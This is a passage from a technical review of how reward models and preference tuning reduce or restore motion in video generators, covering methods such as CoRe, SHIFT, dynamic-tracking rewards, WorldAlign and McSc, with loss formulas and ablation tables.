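Mi and colleagues also froze their latent reward, and motion increased. They alternated reward-based updates to the generator with ordinary training on real portrait videos. The Dynamic Degree of Wan2.1-T2V-14B on VBench rose from 68.06 to 76.39 at 480p and from 61.11 to 84.72 at 720p. Ordinary training alone lowered the 480p figure to 62.50, so the real footage alone cannot explain the gain. Thirty raters made 2,250 comparisons of clips for 25 prompts and preferred this generator to three generators tuned with other methods.

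The difference may be due to the reward model's training data, which had direct labels of motion quality. The training clips also came from a generator of the same family and size as the one the team tuned, so they probably resembled the clips the reward model had to score. The tuned generator was also about ten times larger than the one Su and colleagues used. The results depended on when the reward was applied. Using it only in the first third of denoising lowered Dynamic Degree on VBench to 48.61.

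Weng and colleagues also adapt the reward model's training data to the generator in advance. They generate samples with and without a target attribute, such as an oil-painting style, and measure how close each real example lies to these samples in latent space. Nearby examples have a defined role in training, and more distant ones widen the coverage. The method drops real examples that lack the attribute but lie near only the samples that have it. The remaining examples keep their original labels. This prepares the reward model for the generator's initial output but does not update it as the generator changes.

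### CoRe's training loop

CoRe, Su and colleagues' remedy, retrains the scoring head throughout tuning. Each training example consists of a prompt with a preferred dataset clip $x^+$ and a poorer one $x^-$. One iteration runs as follows:

1. The generator denoises a new sample $\hat{x}$ for the prompt down to a randomly chosen noise level. The algorithm adds noise to the two dataset clips until they reach the same level.
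2. The head takes a training step on the three noisy clips while the generator stays fixed. The algorithm repeats this ten times, with a new sample each time.
3. The head stays fixed while the generator takes one step, with the gradient passing through the last denoising step only.
4. The algorithm updates a moving average of the generator's weights, which the team uses for evaluation.

Let $\ell$ be the head's raw score, before a sigmoid converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The head's loss is

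$$\mathcal{L}_R = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\ell(\hat{x})-\ell(x^+)}\right)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)}\right)\right]$$

Both terms are Bradley-Terry losses that train the head to score the preferred dataset clip higher, the first against the generator's current output and the second against the poorer dataset clip.

Without the second term, the head would only learn to tell generated clips from dataset clips. It could do so from a faint texture that no viewer would notice, and the generator would then raise its score by removing the texture, even if the clips got no better. In the second term, both the better and the poorer clip come from the dataset, so the head must learn some difference in quality to separate them. This term also still provides a training signal when generated clips become hard to distinguish from dataset clips.

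Su and colleagues give static or unstable motion as examples of what makes a clip poor. But in VideoDPO's pairs, the poorer clip may have more motion than the better one. Su and colleagues report no run without the poorer clips, so the benefit of including them is untested.

The generator's loss has three terms, shown here without an optional margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \ell(x^+)-\ell(\hat{x})\right)\right] + \lambda_k\,\mathbb{E}\left[1-e^{-\lVert z(\hat{x})-z(x^+)\rVert^2/2h^2}\right] + \lambda_{\text{fm}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}$$

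The first term uses the matched dataset clip's score as the target for the generated clip. If the dataset clip scores 0.4 and the generated clip −0.1, the loss is 0.5. Once the generated clip also reaches 0.4, the term is zero and a higher score does not lower it further. The second term, which Su and colleagues call the kernel anchor, pulls the generated clip's features towards those of the dataset clip. In this term, $z$ is the head's input feature vector and $h$ sets the width of the kernel. The third term is the flow-matching loss on dataset clips.

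### CoRe's ablations

Refitting the head was not enough to preserve motion. In two runs, Su and colleagues refitted it throughout but gave the generator a fixed target score of 0.9 and left out the kernel anchor. In the slower run, they trained only the head for the first 200 steps.

| Run | Step | Dynamic Degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
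| Fixed target, slower learning | 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 95.59 |
| | 400 | 77.78 | 65.60 | 96.59 |
| | 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 97.50 |
| Fixed target, faster learning | 350 | 83.72 | 62.71 | 94.57 |
| | 400 | 70.83 | 62.79 | 96.32 |
| | 450 | 16.67 | 57.61 | 97.07 |
| CoRe | 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 92.89 |

Dynamic Degree first rose well above the untuned generator's score and then fell below 20. In the faster run, most of the fall happened within 50 steps. Resuming the slower run from step 300 on pairs chosen for motion did not help. Dynamic Degree was 47.22 at step 400, or 58.33 with a moving average of the weights.

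These results weaken the claim that leaving the training data is the central cause. The head had just been trained on the generator's current output at every update, yet the clips still became static. Su and colleagues attribute this to the fixed target. The refitted head gave both generated and dataset clips a score of about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target of 0.9 and the reward kept pushing it. In raw scores, it needed to rise from 0.2 to 2.2. With the relative target, the reward did not push the generator in 44 per cent of steps, and the average reward loss fell from 0.33 to 0.04. Much of CoRe's stability may therefore come from weaker optimisation.

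To compare the generator objectives, the team started three versions from the same checkpoint. According to the appendix, the checkpoint's generator came from step 300 of the slower run and had a Dynamic Degree of about 90.

| Generator objective | Dynamic Degree | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 89.67 | 63.75 |
| Fixed target | 56.94 | 64.09 |
| Relative target | 69.44 | 65.85 |
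| Relative target and kernel anchor | 81.9–84.7 | 61.2–61.5 |

All three versions lost movement compared with the starting point, though the one with the kernel anchor kept the most. Su and colleagues write that the kernel anchor raises Dynamic Degree by 12 to 15 points, but this gain is measured against the relative target alone. They attribute the anchor's effect to the matched dataset clip, whose camera and object movement the generator copies.

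CoRe's extra movement comes with lower imaging quality and subject consistency, both reported as 3.5 points below the untuned generator's. Its imaging quality is almost the same as after 1,000 steps with the frozen reward. Some of the loss in consistency is expected, since movement lowers consistency scores. In still clips, subject consistency did not change, but imaging quality fell from 70.4 to 66.2. Su and colleagues suspect that the generator picked up the look of the 480p dataset clips.

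The main CoRe result is also hard to verify. The appendix lists the scores of all runs, but none matches the reported 86.72, and no whole number of clips out of 72 gives that figure. The peaks of 89.67 and 83.72 in the earlier runs don't correspond to a whole number of clips either. Over six quality measures, the two appendix runs with the full objective average 81.0 and 81.4, compared with 81.4 for the untuned generator and 84.05 for the main result. On the complete VBench suite, Su and colleagues report a rise from 83.96 to 84.92, mostly from better agreement with the prompt. They did not ask people to compare the clips.

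### SHIFT's pixel-motion rewards

SHIFT, the method that Ye and colleagues developed for generators that animate a given image, also updates the reward during tuning, but its rewards measure movement in finished clips. The short-term reward starts from the assumption that a moving point keeps its brightness. If $I$ is brightness and $\mathbf{u}$ the optical flow, the quantity

$$\delta = \frac{\partial I}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla I$$

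should then be zero. Suppose brightness rises by 10 units per pixel from left to right and the scene moves 2 pixels to the right per frame. A fixed pixel darkens by 20 units, the second term adds 20, and $\delta$ is 0. A frozen clip also gives exactly 0, because neither term contains any change. When the team rewarded small values of $\delta$ directly, the clips became blurry and static.

They therefore trained a discriminator, a network that tells real footage from generated clips by their maps of $\delta$. In real footage, $\delta$ has small nonzero values because of lighting changes and sensor noise, whereas generated clips have different errors, such as flicker. A second discriminator provides the long-term reward by judging the paths of randomly chosen points through the whole clip. Each reward is its discriminator's raw score for how real the motion looks, so neither needs human labels.

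The generator's loss combines its own samples $\tilde{x}$ with real clips $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tilde{A}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_t)-\tilde{\epsilon}\rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t)-\epsilon\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's prediction of the added noise. The advantage $\tilde{A}$ is a sample's reward, divided by a temperature $\beta$, minus the average for the current batch. The first term reinforces samples with above-average motion scores and pushes the generator away from the others. The second term is the ordinary training loss, which is the anchor. Ye and colleagues keep training the discriminators on the newest samples, in what they call adversarial updates. The discriminators' gradients never enter the generator, unlike those of CoRe's reward head.

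SHIFT's discriminators learn only to distinguish real clips from generated ones, an approach Su and colleagues warn against. The approach is easier to defend in SHIFT because the discriminators use only motion features and Ye and colleagues assume that the motion in real footage is correct.

Ordinary training on real footage had reduced the motion in videos from SVD and Wan2.2-TI2V. After SHIFT training on the same footage, their motion scores hardly changed, ending at 4.40 for SVD and 2.93 for Wan2.2-TI2V. On SVD, each SHIFT epoch took 2.46 times as long as an epoch of ordinary training, while each Flow-GRPO epoch took 19.35 times as long.

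An ablation on SVD added the components in stages. With a shared noise level, both terms of the loss use the same amount of noise in each step. VBench's motion category combines Dynamic Degree with smoothness and absence of flicker. A lower Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) is better.

| Components | VBench appearance | VBench motion | Motion score | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 83.68 | 85.89 | 4.39 | 395.87 |
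| Short-term reward | 81.62 | 91.01 | 4.29 | 502.60 |
| Short-term reward, shared noise | 82.53 | 87.18 | 3.75 | 472.20 |
| The same with adversarial updates | 83.06 | 87.28 | 3.75 | 451.20 |
| Both rewards, shared noise | 82.48 | 89.31 | 4.14 | 460.00 |
| Both rewards, shared noise, adversarial updates | 83.63 | 86.98 | 4.35 | 401.76 |

The short-term reward alone produced the highest VBench motion score, but appearance and FVD worsened and the separate motion score fell slightly. Ye and colleagues call this reward hacking. With both rewards, adversarial updates improved appearance by 1.15 points, lowered FVD by 58 and raised the separate motion score from 4.14 to 4.35, but they lowered the VBench motion score by 2.33 points.

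On all four measures, the complete version is also the closest to the untuned generator. The adversarial updates may have prevented hacking, or they may only have reduced what the generator could gain by changing. The main SVD results are ambiguous in the same way. Ordinary training reduced FVD from 396 to 323, while SHIFT left it at 396. SHIFT prevented the loss of motion, but the generator hardly improved on these measures.

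## Correcting the reward so that it registers motion

If a reward favours still clips, the obvious remedy is to add a term that rewards movement. Choi and colleagues tried this on Wan2.1-1.3B with three mixtures of rewards. They tuned the generator with reward-based velocity matching (RVM), their form of velocity regression, without the anchor.

| Reward | Dynamic Degree |
|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 54.17 |
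| VideoReward (text alignment, motion quality, visual quality) | 2.78 |
| The same, with HPSv3 in place of visual quality | 5.56 |
| The same again, plus an optical-flow reward | 75.00 |

The four figures correspond to 39, 2, 4 and 54 moving clips out of 72. Every mixture included VideoReward's motion-quality score, but the score did not preserve movement. This is consistent with the motion ladder, where the score rose as Li and colleagues removed movement. The last two mixtures differ only in the optical-flow reward, so the rise in Dynamic Degree from 5.56 to 75.00 is strong evidence that a reward for movement can reverse motion collapse, at least by that measure.

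### The dynamic-tracking reward

Choi and colleagues call the added term the dynamic-tracking reward. Their training clips have 53 frames at 15 frames per second. The program picks eight pairs of neighbouring frames, spread evenly over the clip, and estimates the optical flow within each pair with RAFT. It then averages the displacement of the fastest 5 per cent of pixels. If $m_k$ is that average for pair $k$, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the frame, the reward is

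$$R_{\text{dt}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\min\left(\frac{m_k}{\tau},\,1\right), \qquad \tau = \frac{6\,\min(H,W)}{256}$$

For 832 × 480 clips, the threshold $\tau$ is 11.25 pixels. A pair with a displacement of 4.5 pixels contributes 0.4, any pair at or above the threshold contributes 1, and a frozen clip scores 0.

The full mixture is a weighted sum in which text alignment has a weight of 1.5, motion quality 1.0, dynamic tracking 0.7, and two versions of the HPSv3 score 0.1 each. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of each clip's prompt group from the clip's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation over the whole batch.

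The dynamic-tracking reward is nearly the same as the Dynamic Degree test. Both use RAFT, the fastest 5 per cent of pixels and the same threshold. The result of 75.00 therefore shows that the generator learned to produce the motion the reward measures, but it is not an independent check on that motion. Full reward requires faster motion than a pass on the test. VBench compares frames about an eighth of a second apart, so a steady speed of about 6 pixels per frame passes. The reward compares frames a fifteenth of a second apart and keeps rising up to 11.25 pixels per frame.

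Other measures suggest that the moving subjects stay intact. Subject consistency usually falls when clips move more, but here it rose from 91.78 to 98.31, and imaging quality rose from 54.75 to 72.02. The score for absence of flicker fell slightly, from 98.95 to 97.25.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Choi and colleagues trained and ran the tuned generator without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that strengthens the prompt's influence by comparing the network's predictions with and without the prompt. The tuned generator's Dynamic Degree is 21 points higher than that of the untuned generator without guidance, but only 10 points higher than that of the untuned generator with guidance, which scores 65.28.

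### Why a similar reward only slowed the decline

The RAFT-based reward that Fu and colleagues added to HPSv3 only slowed the loss of motion on the same generator. They do not give its formula or weight, so readers can only infer the cause of the disagreement from the differences in design.

One possible explanation is the weight given to the movement reward. In Choi and colleagues' mixture, an extra point on both versions of HPSv3 adds 0.2 to the total, and the full range of the dynamic-tracking reward adds 0.7. Going from no movement to the maximum movement score therefore adds as much as 3.5 points of HPSv3. If Fu and colleagues had added a reward with the same range at equal weight, the maximum movement score would have counted as much as one point of HPSv3. FlowAWR raised HPSv3 by 3.4 points in their main experiment, so gains in HPSv3 could easily have outweighed a movement reward of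 that size.

The cap may also matter. Suppose one clip moves 2 pixels per frame and another moves 40. Their average of 21 pixels looks adequate, although the first clip is nearly still. With the cap, the two clips score 0.18 and 1. Making the fast clip faster doesn't raise the reward, so the generator can improve only by adding movement to the slow one. Without a cap, the reward could rise or hold steady while fewer and fewer clips passed the Dynamic Degree test.

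Choi and colleagues' mixture also includes text alignment, which can penalise a clip that lacks the action described in its prompt. Text alignment alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because their second mixture also included it and only 5.56 per cent of the resulting clips moved.

The choice of optimiser can change the outcome even when the reward stays the same. Choi and colleagues tuned SkyReels-I2V, which animates a given image, with three velocity-regression methods, all using the same mixture of rewards, including one for movement. One of the three methods, RAM, keeps the generator close to a frozen copy of the original.

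| Optimiser | Dynamic Degree | HPSv3 | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned, no guidance) | 64.63 | 3.18 | 0.06 |
| DiffusionNFT | 47.56 | 6.43 | 0.61 |
| RAM | 51.22 | 6.57 | 0.49 |
| RVM | 72.36 | 6.03 | 0.41 |

Movement declined with DiffusionNFT and RAM despite a movement reward, much as in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Both methods gained slightly more than RVM on HPSv3 and motion quality. The three optimisers therefore produced different trade-offs between the same rewards, and a movement term strong enough for one may be too weak for another.

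RVM did not always preserve motion either. After the team tuned SkyReels-I2V at its native resolution of 960 × 544, its Dynamic Degree was 49.19. The untuned generator scored 54.10 without guidance and 38.62 with it.

The two teams' results are compatible if the effect depends on the movement term's weight relative to the other rewards. Runs with different weights would test this, but Choi and colleagues report only a weight of 0.7.

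TaRoS, from *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2026), also concerns how the reward is constructed. Choi and colleagues cite its published results on Wan2.1-1.3B, which show no gain in motion over DanceGRPO. Dynamic Degree is 57.67 for TaRoS and 58.33 for both DanceGRPO and a variant, TaRoS-72B. The overall VBench score is slightly higher, at 79.84 for TaRoS and 80.56 for TaRoS-72B, compared with 79.46 for DanceGRPO. These runs used 50 sampling steps and guidance, so they are not directly comparable with RVM's results.

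### How a generator can exploit a movement reward

The main objection to rewarding movement is that a generator can hack this reward too. An object that jumps 12 pixels right in one frame and 12 pixels back in the next goes nowhere, but the dynamic-tracking reward gives it the maximum score because the formula uses only the size of each displacement, not its direction. A shaking camera or a melting face can also produce large displacements.

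Fu and colleagues saw a possible case of this in their own evaluation. A version of Flash-GRPO trained with additional example videos had the highest Dynamic Degree in their main comparison, 58.26. In one of its clips, a dinosaur and a kitten deform as they play basketball. Fu and colleagues suggest that such deformation may have inflated the score.

The cap in the dynamic-tracking reward limits the incentive, since nothing is gained by moving faster than the threshold. For SkyReels-I2V, Choi and colleagues went further and used a second version that also penalises too much movement. For each pair of frames, it subtracts the median displacement of all pixels from the average of the fastest 5 per cent, then averages the result over the eight pairs. If $m$ is this average, the reward is

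$$R_{\text{dt2}} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{m-3}{2},0,1\right)\cdot\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{8-m}{3},0,1\right)$$

where clip limits each factor to the range from 0 to 1. The reward is 0 up to 3 pixels, rises to 1 at 5 pixels and falls back to 0 at 8. Subtracting the median removes movement that the whole picture shares. If the camera pans and every pixel shifts by 6 pixels, the fastest pixels and the median agree, $m$ is 0 and the clip earns nothing. The generator therefore cannot collect this reward by panning or shaking the camera evenly.

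A trembling hand or a deforming face can still fall in the rewarded range. Choi and colleagues rely on the other rewards in the mixture to discourage these defects, but VideoReward's motion-quality score and HPSv3 both have weaknesses.

### A reward model with frame differences as an input

Li and colleagues built the sensitivity to motion into the reward model itself. Because their linear probe had found that the base model's features barely register a mild loss of motion, they gave the network a second input, computed from the pixel values $x_t$ of neighbouring frames in the edited video:

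$$\Delta_t = \tanh(x_{t+1}-x_t)$$

The tanh function leaves small differences almost unchanged and keeps large ones between −1 and 1. In a frozen clip, all the differences are zero. In a hold-2 clip, which shows every second frame twice, every other difference is zero. A network should easily detect this pattern, although the individual pictures look normal. The model combines the differences with its ordinary video features at the fourth block of Qwen3-VL-32B, and small trainable adapters adjust the network to the new input.

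Frame differences are only a rough guide to movement. A flickering lamp produces large differences without moving, while a plain grey wall can slide past the camera and produce almost none. The model has to learn from examples which changes belong to good motion, and Li and colleagues trained it on two sets of pairs in which the original edit should always win:

- In the first set, the other clip is a hold-2, hold-4 or frozen version of the edit.
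- In the second, the other clip has fabricated motion. The program shifts each frame by a random amount, up to 6 pixels on each axis, and rotates it by up to 2 degrees, so that the picture shakes.

The team uses the shaking clips to answer the main objection. Neighbouring frames in such a clip can easily differ by 2 degrees of rotation, which moves a point 400 pixels from the centre by about 14 pixels. The original dynamic-tracking reward could give full marks for that movement, but these pairs train the model to score the shaking clip below the original clip.

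Training only on these pairs weakened the model's judgement of general quality. The team therefore added a distillation anchor, which compares the model's scores with those of a frozen copy of the base reward model on ordinary edits. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{ladder}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}^{\text{ladder}} + \lambda_{\text{fake}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}^{\text{fake}} + \lambda_{\text{anchor}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

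The first two terms are Bradley-Terry losses on the two sets of pairs. The anchor term encourages a high correlation between the two models' scores within each batch. Correlation does not depend on the zero point or scale of the scores. The new model can therefore shift all its scores without penalty, as long as it still separates good edits from poor ones much as the old model did. The $\lambda$ values weight the three terms.

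### What each part of the motion-aware model contributes

On the motion ladder, the finished model ranked the original first for all 120 edits. Its capture rate was therefore 0 per cent, with an upper confidence limit of 3.1 per cent, compared with 76 to 98 per cent for the rewards that Li and colleagues used as baselines. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with human quality ratings, compared with 0.55 for the composite reward. The new model is more robust without agreeing less with people, but the data do not show that it judges quality better.

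The model also detected kinds of lost motion that it had not been trained on. It scored the original above a smoothly slowed version in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for VideoReward's motion-quality score. It also scored the original above a version with a frozen middle section in 91 per cent of cases, and above one with four short freezes in 100 per cent.

Li and colleagues then removed one component at a time. They tested hold-2 clips from an editing model that had supplied no training data.

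| Reward model | Original beats hold-2 (%) | Original beats shaking clip (%) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 100 | 0.57 |
| Without distillation anchor | 87 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Without fabricated-motion pairs | 100 | 53 | 0.49 |
| Without frame differences | 47 | 67 | 0.56 |

The frame differences account for nearly all the sensitivity to mild loss of motion. The anchor preserved much of the agreement with human ratings.

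Li and colleagues write that the model turns into a motion maximiser when they omit the fabricated-motion pairs, but the figure of 53 per cent supports a weaker conclusion. A model that simply rewarded more movement would prefer the shaking clip nearly every time, whereas this one chose each clip about equally often. It could not distinguish coherent movement from shaking, which is still a weakness that a generator might exploit.

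The complete model also only partly answers the objection. When one clip in a human-rated pair had coherent movement borrowed from another video, the model agreed with the majority of raters only 77 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent on hold-2 and 93 per cent on hold-4. Shaking is easy to recognise as false movement, and a generator could learn subtler kinds.

### Motion under tuning, and a flow reward that lost it

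Li and colleagues fine-tuned two generators with the new reward, using DRaFT-1, to test whether it also preserves motion during optimisation. They compared it with a reward they call RAFT flow. CLIP-T again measures how well the clip matches its text.

| Generator | Reward | Change in movement (%) | Change in CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniVideo | Motion-aware model | +1 | 0.00 |
| UniVideo | RAFT flow | −35 | +0.05 |
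| CogVideoX-2b | Motion-aware model | +9 | +0.02 |
| CogVideoX-2b | RAFT flow | −88 | −0.01 |

The motion-aware reward kept movement close to its starting level on both generators. On UniVideo, however, the match to the text did not change either, so it is unclear whether the reward guided the generator towards better edits that still moved or had little effect on the edits. Li and colleagues did not ask people to judge the tuned clips.

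Li and colleagues never define the RAFT flow reward, so the loss of 88 per cent may not be strong evidence against rewards based on optical flow. If the RAFT reward rewards low warping error, it favours still clips by design. It would then have little in common with the dynamic-tracking reward, which favours large displacements, and its failure would be irrelevant to the disagreement between Choi and Fu.

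Another flow term in the same work measures how well the motion in the edited clip matches the motion in the source video. Adding it to the base reward with a weight of about 0.85 increased movement on UniVideo by 12 per cent in fine-tuning and by 52 per cent in latent optimisation. On the ladder, the term lowered the base reward's capture rate from 51 to 31 per cent, while the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.46. The term alone correlated with human ratings at 0.40, compared with −0.09 for the raw amount of movement, which suggests that in edits the right movement matters more than the amount.

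Comparing with the source also makes the reward harder to hack, since shaking would not match the original action. But the method needs a source video, and a text-to-video generator has none to show how the subject should move.

### WorldAlign and the still camera

A reward can suppress motion even when its designers mean it to judge something else entirely. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *WorldAlign*, wanted generators that animate an image to keep buildings, furniture and other fixed objects in a consistent shape as the viewpoint changes. Their geometric reward works as follows:

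1. A segmentation network finds the moving subject and tracks it through the clip.
2. A pretrained geometry network estimates a 3D position for every pixel, together with the camera's position in each frame.
3. The program removes the subject's points, merges the rest from all frames into one cloud, and projects this cloud back into every frame.
4. The reward is the negative of the average squared difference between the projected pixels and the actual ones, again leaving out the subject.

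A simpler version, which the team calls direct reprojection, keeps the subject in the cloud. A walking dog then appears in the cloud at every position it has occupied, so the reward penalises its movement. Masking the subject removes that penalty, but the generator can still reduce the error by keeping the camera still, because a scene seen from only one place cannot look inconsistent.

He and colleagues therefore added a camera reward. They define camera motion $m$ as the average shift plus the average rotation between neighbouring frames, and penalise clips that fall short of a threshold $\tau$:

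$$R_{\text{cam}} = -\max(0,\ \tau - m)$$

A third reward scores the subject's motion and appearance. Before training, a vision-language model writes a list of yes-or-no questions for each image and prompt. For a bear walking along a path, one question is whether the bear visibly moves its body or limbs, apart from any effect of the camera. Others cover physical plausibility, shape and texture. During training, a vision-language model answers the questions, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers. GRPO normalises each of the three rewards separately within a group and combines them into one advantage.

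The team tested the parts on Wan2.2-TI2V-5B with 100 held-out images. In the table below, subject movement is the percentage of clips in which the judge found that the subject moved as intended. Epipolar error was not part of the training reward. It measures how far matching points in the fixed parts of two frames are from being consistent with a single camera movement, so lower is better.

| Rewards | Dynamic Degree | Subject movement (%) | Epipolar error |
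|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 63 | 63 | 0.463 |
| Direct reprojection | 24 | 18 | 0.298 |
| Direct reprojection, camera | 64 | 22 | 0.324 |
| Direct reprojection, camera, checklist | 69 | 55 | 0.338 |
| Masked reprojection | 42 | 55 | 0.289 |
| Masked reprojection, camera | 70 | 64 | 0.317 |
| Masked reprojection, camera, checklist | 72 | 85 | 0.321 |

Masked reprojection alone reduced Dynamic Degree from 63 to 42, and the camera reward raised it to 70. The epipolar error rose a little when the camera started moving again, but stayed well below the untuned generator's.

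A generator can satisfy a reward for movement by moving the camera past nearly frozen animals and people, as happened under direct reprojection with the camera reward. Dynamic Degree recovered to 64, slightly above its starting value, but the subject moved as intended in only 22 per cent of clips. A developer who looked only at Dynamic Degree would have concluded that the motion had returned.

The full design addresses the objection with three separate components. The camera reward stops increasing once the camera moves enough, the geometric reward penalises distortion of the background, and the checklist assesses the subject separately. The design still has loopholes. For example, the camera reward adds up the size of each movement, so a camera that shakes back and forth can meet the threshold as well as one that pans steadily. The 85 per cent figure for subject movement is also not fully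 independent of the training, because it comes from the type of question that the training rewarded.

Rewarding geometric consistency through preference pairs also reduces motion. He et al. also tuned Wan2.2-TI2V-5B with Epipolar-DPO, which chooses the winner of each pair by its epipolar error, and the model's Dynamic Degree score fell from 63 to 31. With VideoGPA, which discards candidates with too little camera motion, the score fell only to 54.

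### Many questions in place of one score

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) takes its feedback from a frozen vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without training a reward model or collecting preferences. The simplest version trains the generator to increase the probability that this model answers "yes" when asked whether the video matches the prompt. But a single answer covers objects, actions and interactions together. The generator may increase the probability of "yes" through some superficial feature, and the answer gives little information about what needs correcting.

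The full method splits the feedback into questions about text alignment, physical plausibility and visual quality. A language model breaks each caption into its objects, people, attributes and interactions, then writes questions about them. Every question has a prepared answer of "yes" or "no" with an explanation. For physical plausibility and visual quality, the vision-language model also receives a real video with the same caption for comparison. The training set contains 5,077 captioned videos and 24,252 questions.

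The loss measures how improbable the prepared answers are, given the generated video $v$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log p\left(y_i^{(t)} \mid v, q_i, y_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is a question, $y_i^{(t)}$ is the $t$-th token of its prepared answer, $y_i^{(<t)}$ is the tokens before it, and $M$ is the total number of tokens. When there is a real video, the vision-language model takes it as input along with $v$. If the model gives the correct "yes" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum, but at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The gradient passes back through the vision-language model and the decoder into the last few sampling steps, as in DRaFT, and changes the generator so that its clips fit the answers better.

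On VBench-2.0, a newer benchmark, Wan2.1-1.3B scored 55.38 after this tuning, compared with 52.99 before it and 53.55 after tuning on VideoReward. The total covers creativity, common sense, controllability, human fidelity and physics, so the gain alone does not show that the clips move more.

*Diffusion-DRF* has no reward term for the amount of movement, so trembling or shaking doesn't directly raise the reward. It guards against still clips with questions about the actions in the caption. A clip of a frozen skateboarder should fail a question about whether he jumps, although it may pass those about sharpness and physics. A partial loss of motion is harder to catch this way. If Qwen2.5-VL is as insensitive to hold-2 clips as Claude Opus 4.8 was in Li and colleagues' test, a generator could slow its clips considerably before the answers changed.

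## Correcting the preference pairs

DPO's loss uses the generator itself as the reward model, so there is no separate reward model to fix, and any bias in the labels is trained directly into the generator. For each pair, an update lowers the generator's prediction error on the winner and raises it on the loser. If the winner is a clean, still clip and the loser is a moving one with a distorted arm, the label doesn't record which difference decided the choice, so the update favours stillness as well as the undistorted arm.

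In the worked example on preference labels, still clips won 58.2 per cent of the pairs. At the start of training, 58 of every 100 updates would push the generator towards the still clip and 42 towards the moving one. The loss gives less weight to pairs that the generator already ranks correctly, so the two groups of updates balance once the implicit reward of still clips is 0.33 higher. A separate reward model would learn the same gap, and a small $\beta$ magnifies it as in reinforcement learning.

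Training on human preferences can also reduce motion. When Wu and colleagues trained a generator with ordinary DPO on human choices, its Dynamic Degree fell from 83.69 to 72.55 on MotionBench, their set of 419 prompts about vigorous action. Developers can correct the pairs by changing how much each clip counts in training, giving the two clips similar motion, or using real footage as the preferred clip.

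### Motion-corrective weights

McSc, Yang and colleagues' method, keeps ordinary pairs but changes each clip's weight in the loss. The team first trains a vision-language model to label the pairs. In one training stage, the model rates single aspects of a clip and gets extra reward if its written reasoning supports its rating. In the next, it compares two clips aspect by aspect before choosing one. For each prompt, the highest-scoring of several generated clips becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring becomes the loser.

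The same model scores object motion and camera motion. Let $\Delta_{\text{om}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cm}}$ be the winner's scores for these minus the loser's. The weights are

$$w_w = 0.5 + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{om}} + \Delta_{\text{cm}}), \qquad w_l = 2 - w_w$$

If the clips move equally, both weights are 1 and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. If the winner scores one point lower on both kinds of motion, the sigmoid gives 0.12, so the winner's weight is 0.62 and the loser's is 1.38. If the winner scores one point higher on both, the weights swap. Both weights always stay between 0.5 and 1.5.

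Let $d(x) = e_\theta(x) - e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the amount by which the tuned generator's error on a clip exceeds the reference model's. The weights enter the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\,[\,w_w\,d(x_w) - w_l\,d(x_l)\,]\right)\right]$$

Yang and colleagues explain that a winner with little motion gets a smaller weight, which should reduce the bias towards still clips. The formula weakens the pull towards such a winner, but it also strengthens the push away from the moving loser, from 1 to 1.38, which trains the generator to avoid the moving clip.

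A simplified calculation shows how the two changes combine. It replaces the whole velocity prediction with a single number, the amount of movement. The still winner moves 2 pixels and the moving loser moves 10. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the distance from the target, so the force from each clip is its weight times its distance from the current prediction. The table gives the sum of the two forces, both of which reduce movement.

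| Current prediction (pixels) | Push towards stillness, ordinary DPO | Push towards stillness, McSc weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

The weights help when the generator's prediction is closer to the moving clip but do harm when it is closer to the still one. Such a pair would therefore push a generator that has already lost movement harder towards stillness.

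When the moving clip wins a pair, each clip keeps the weight it had before, 1.38 for the moving clip and 0.62 for the still one. The forces are therefore the same sizes as in the table but act in the opposite direction. If still clips win 58 per cent of the pairs, the pairs that moving clips win are too few to restore the balance, and the combined push favours stillness whatever the current prediction.

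Applying the winner's weight to the whole pair would do more to correct the bias. Pairs won by the still clip would have a weight of 0.62, and pairs won by the moving clip a weight of 1.38. Still clips win 58.2 per cent of pairs and moving clips 41.8 per cent, so the weighted totals would be 36 to 58 in favour of movement. Yang and colleagues do not report a run with this design.

### What McSc did to motion

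The measured results are better than this calculation suggests. Yang and colleagues tuned VideoCrafter2 on 10,000 pairs and tested each half of the motion correction separately.

| Tuning of VideoCrafter2 | Dynamic Degree | Motion smoothness | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.50 | 97.73 | 80.44 |
| Supervised training on winners | 40.06 | 96.15 | 78.47 |
| VideoDPO | 32.64 | 92.18 | 81.93 |
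| McSc, object motion only | 40.57 | 96.07 | 83.15 |
| McSc, camera motion only | 38.65 | 95.33 | 82.81 |
| McSc, both | 43.26 | 97.88 | 83.97 |

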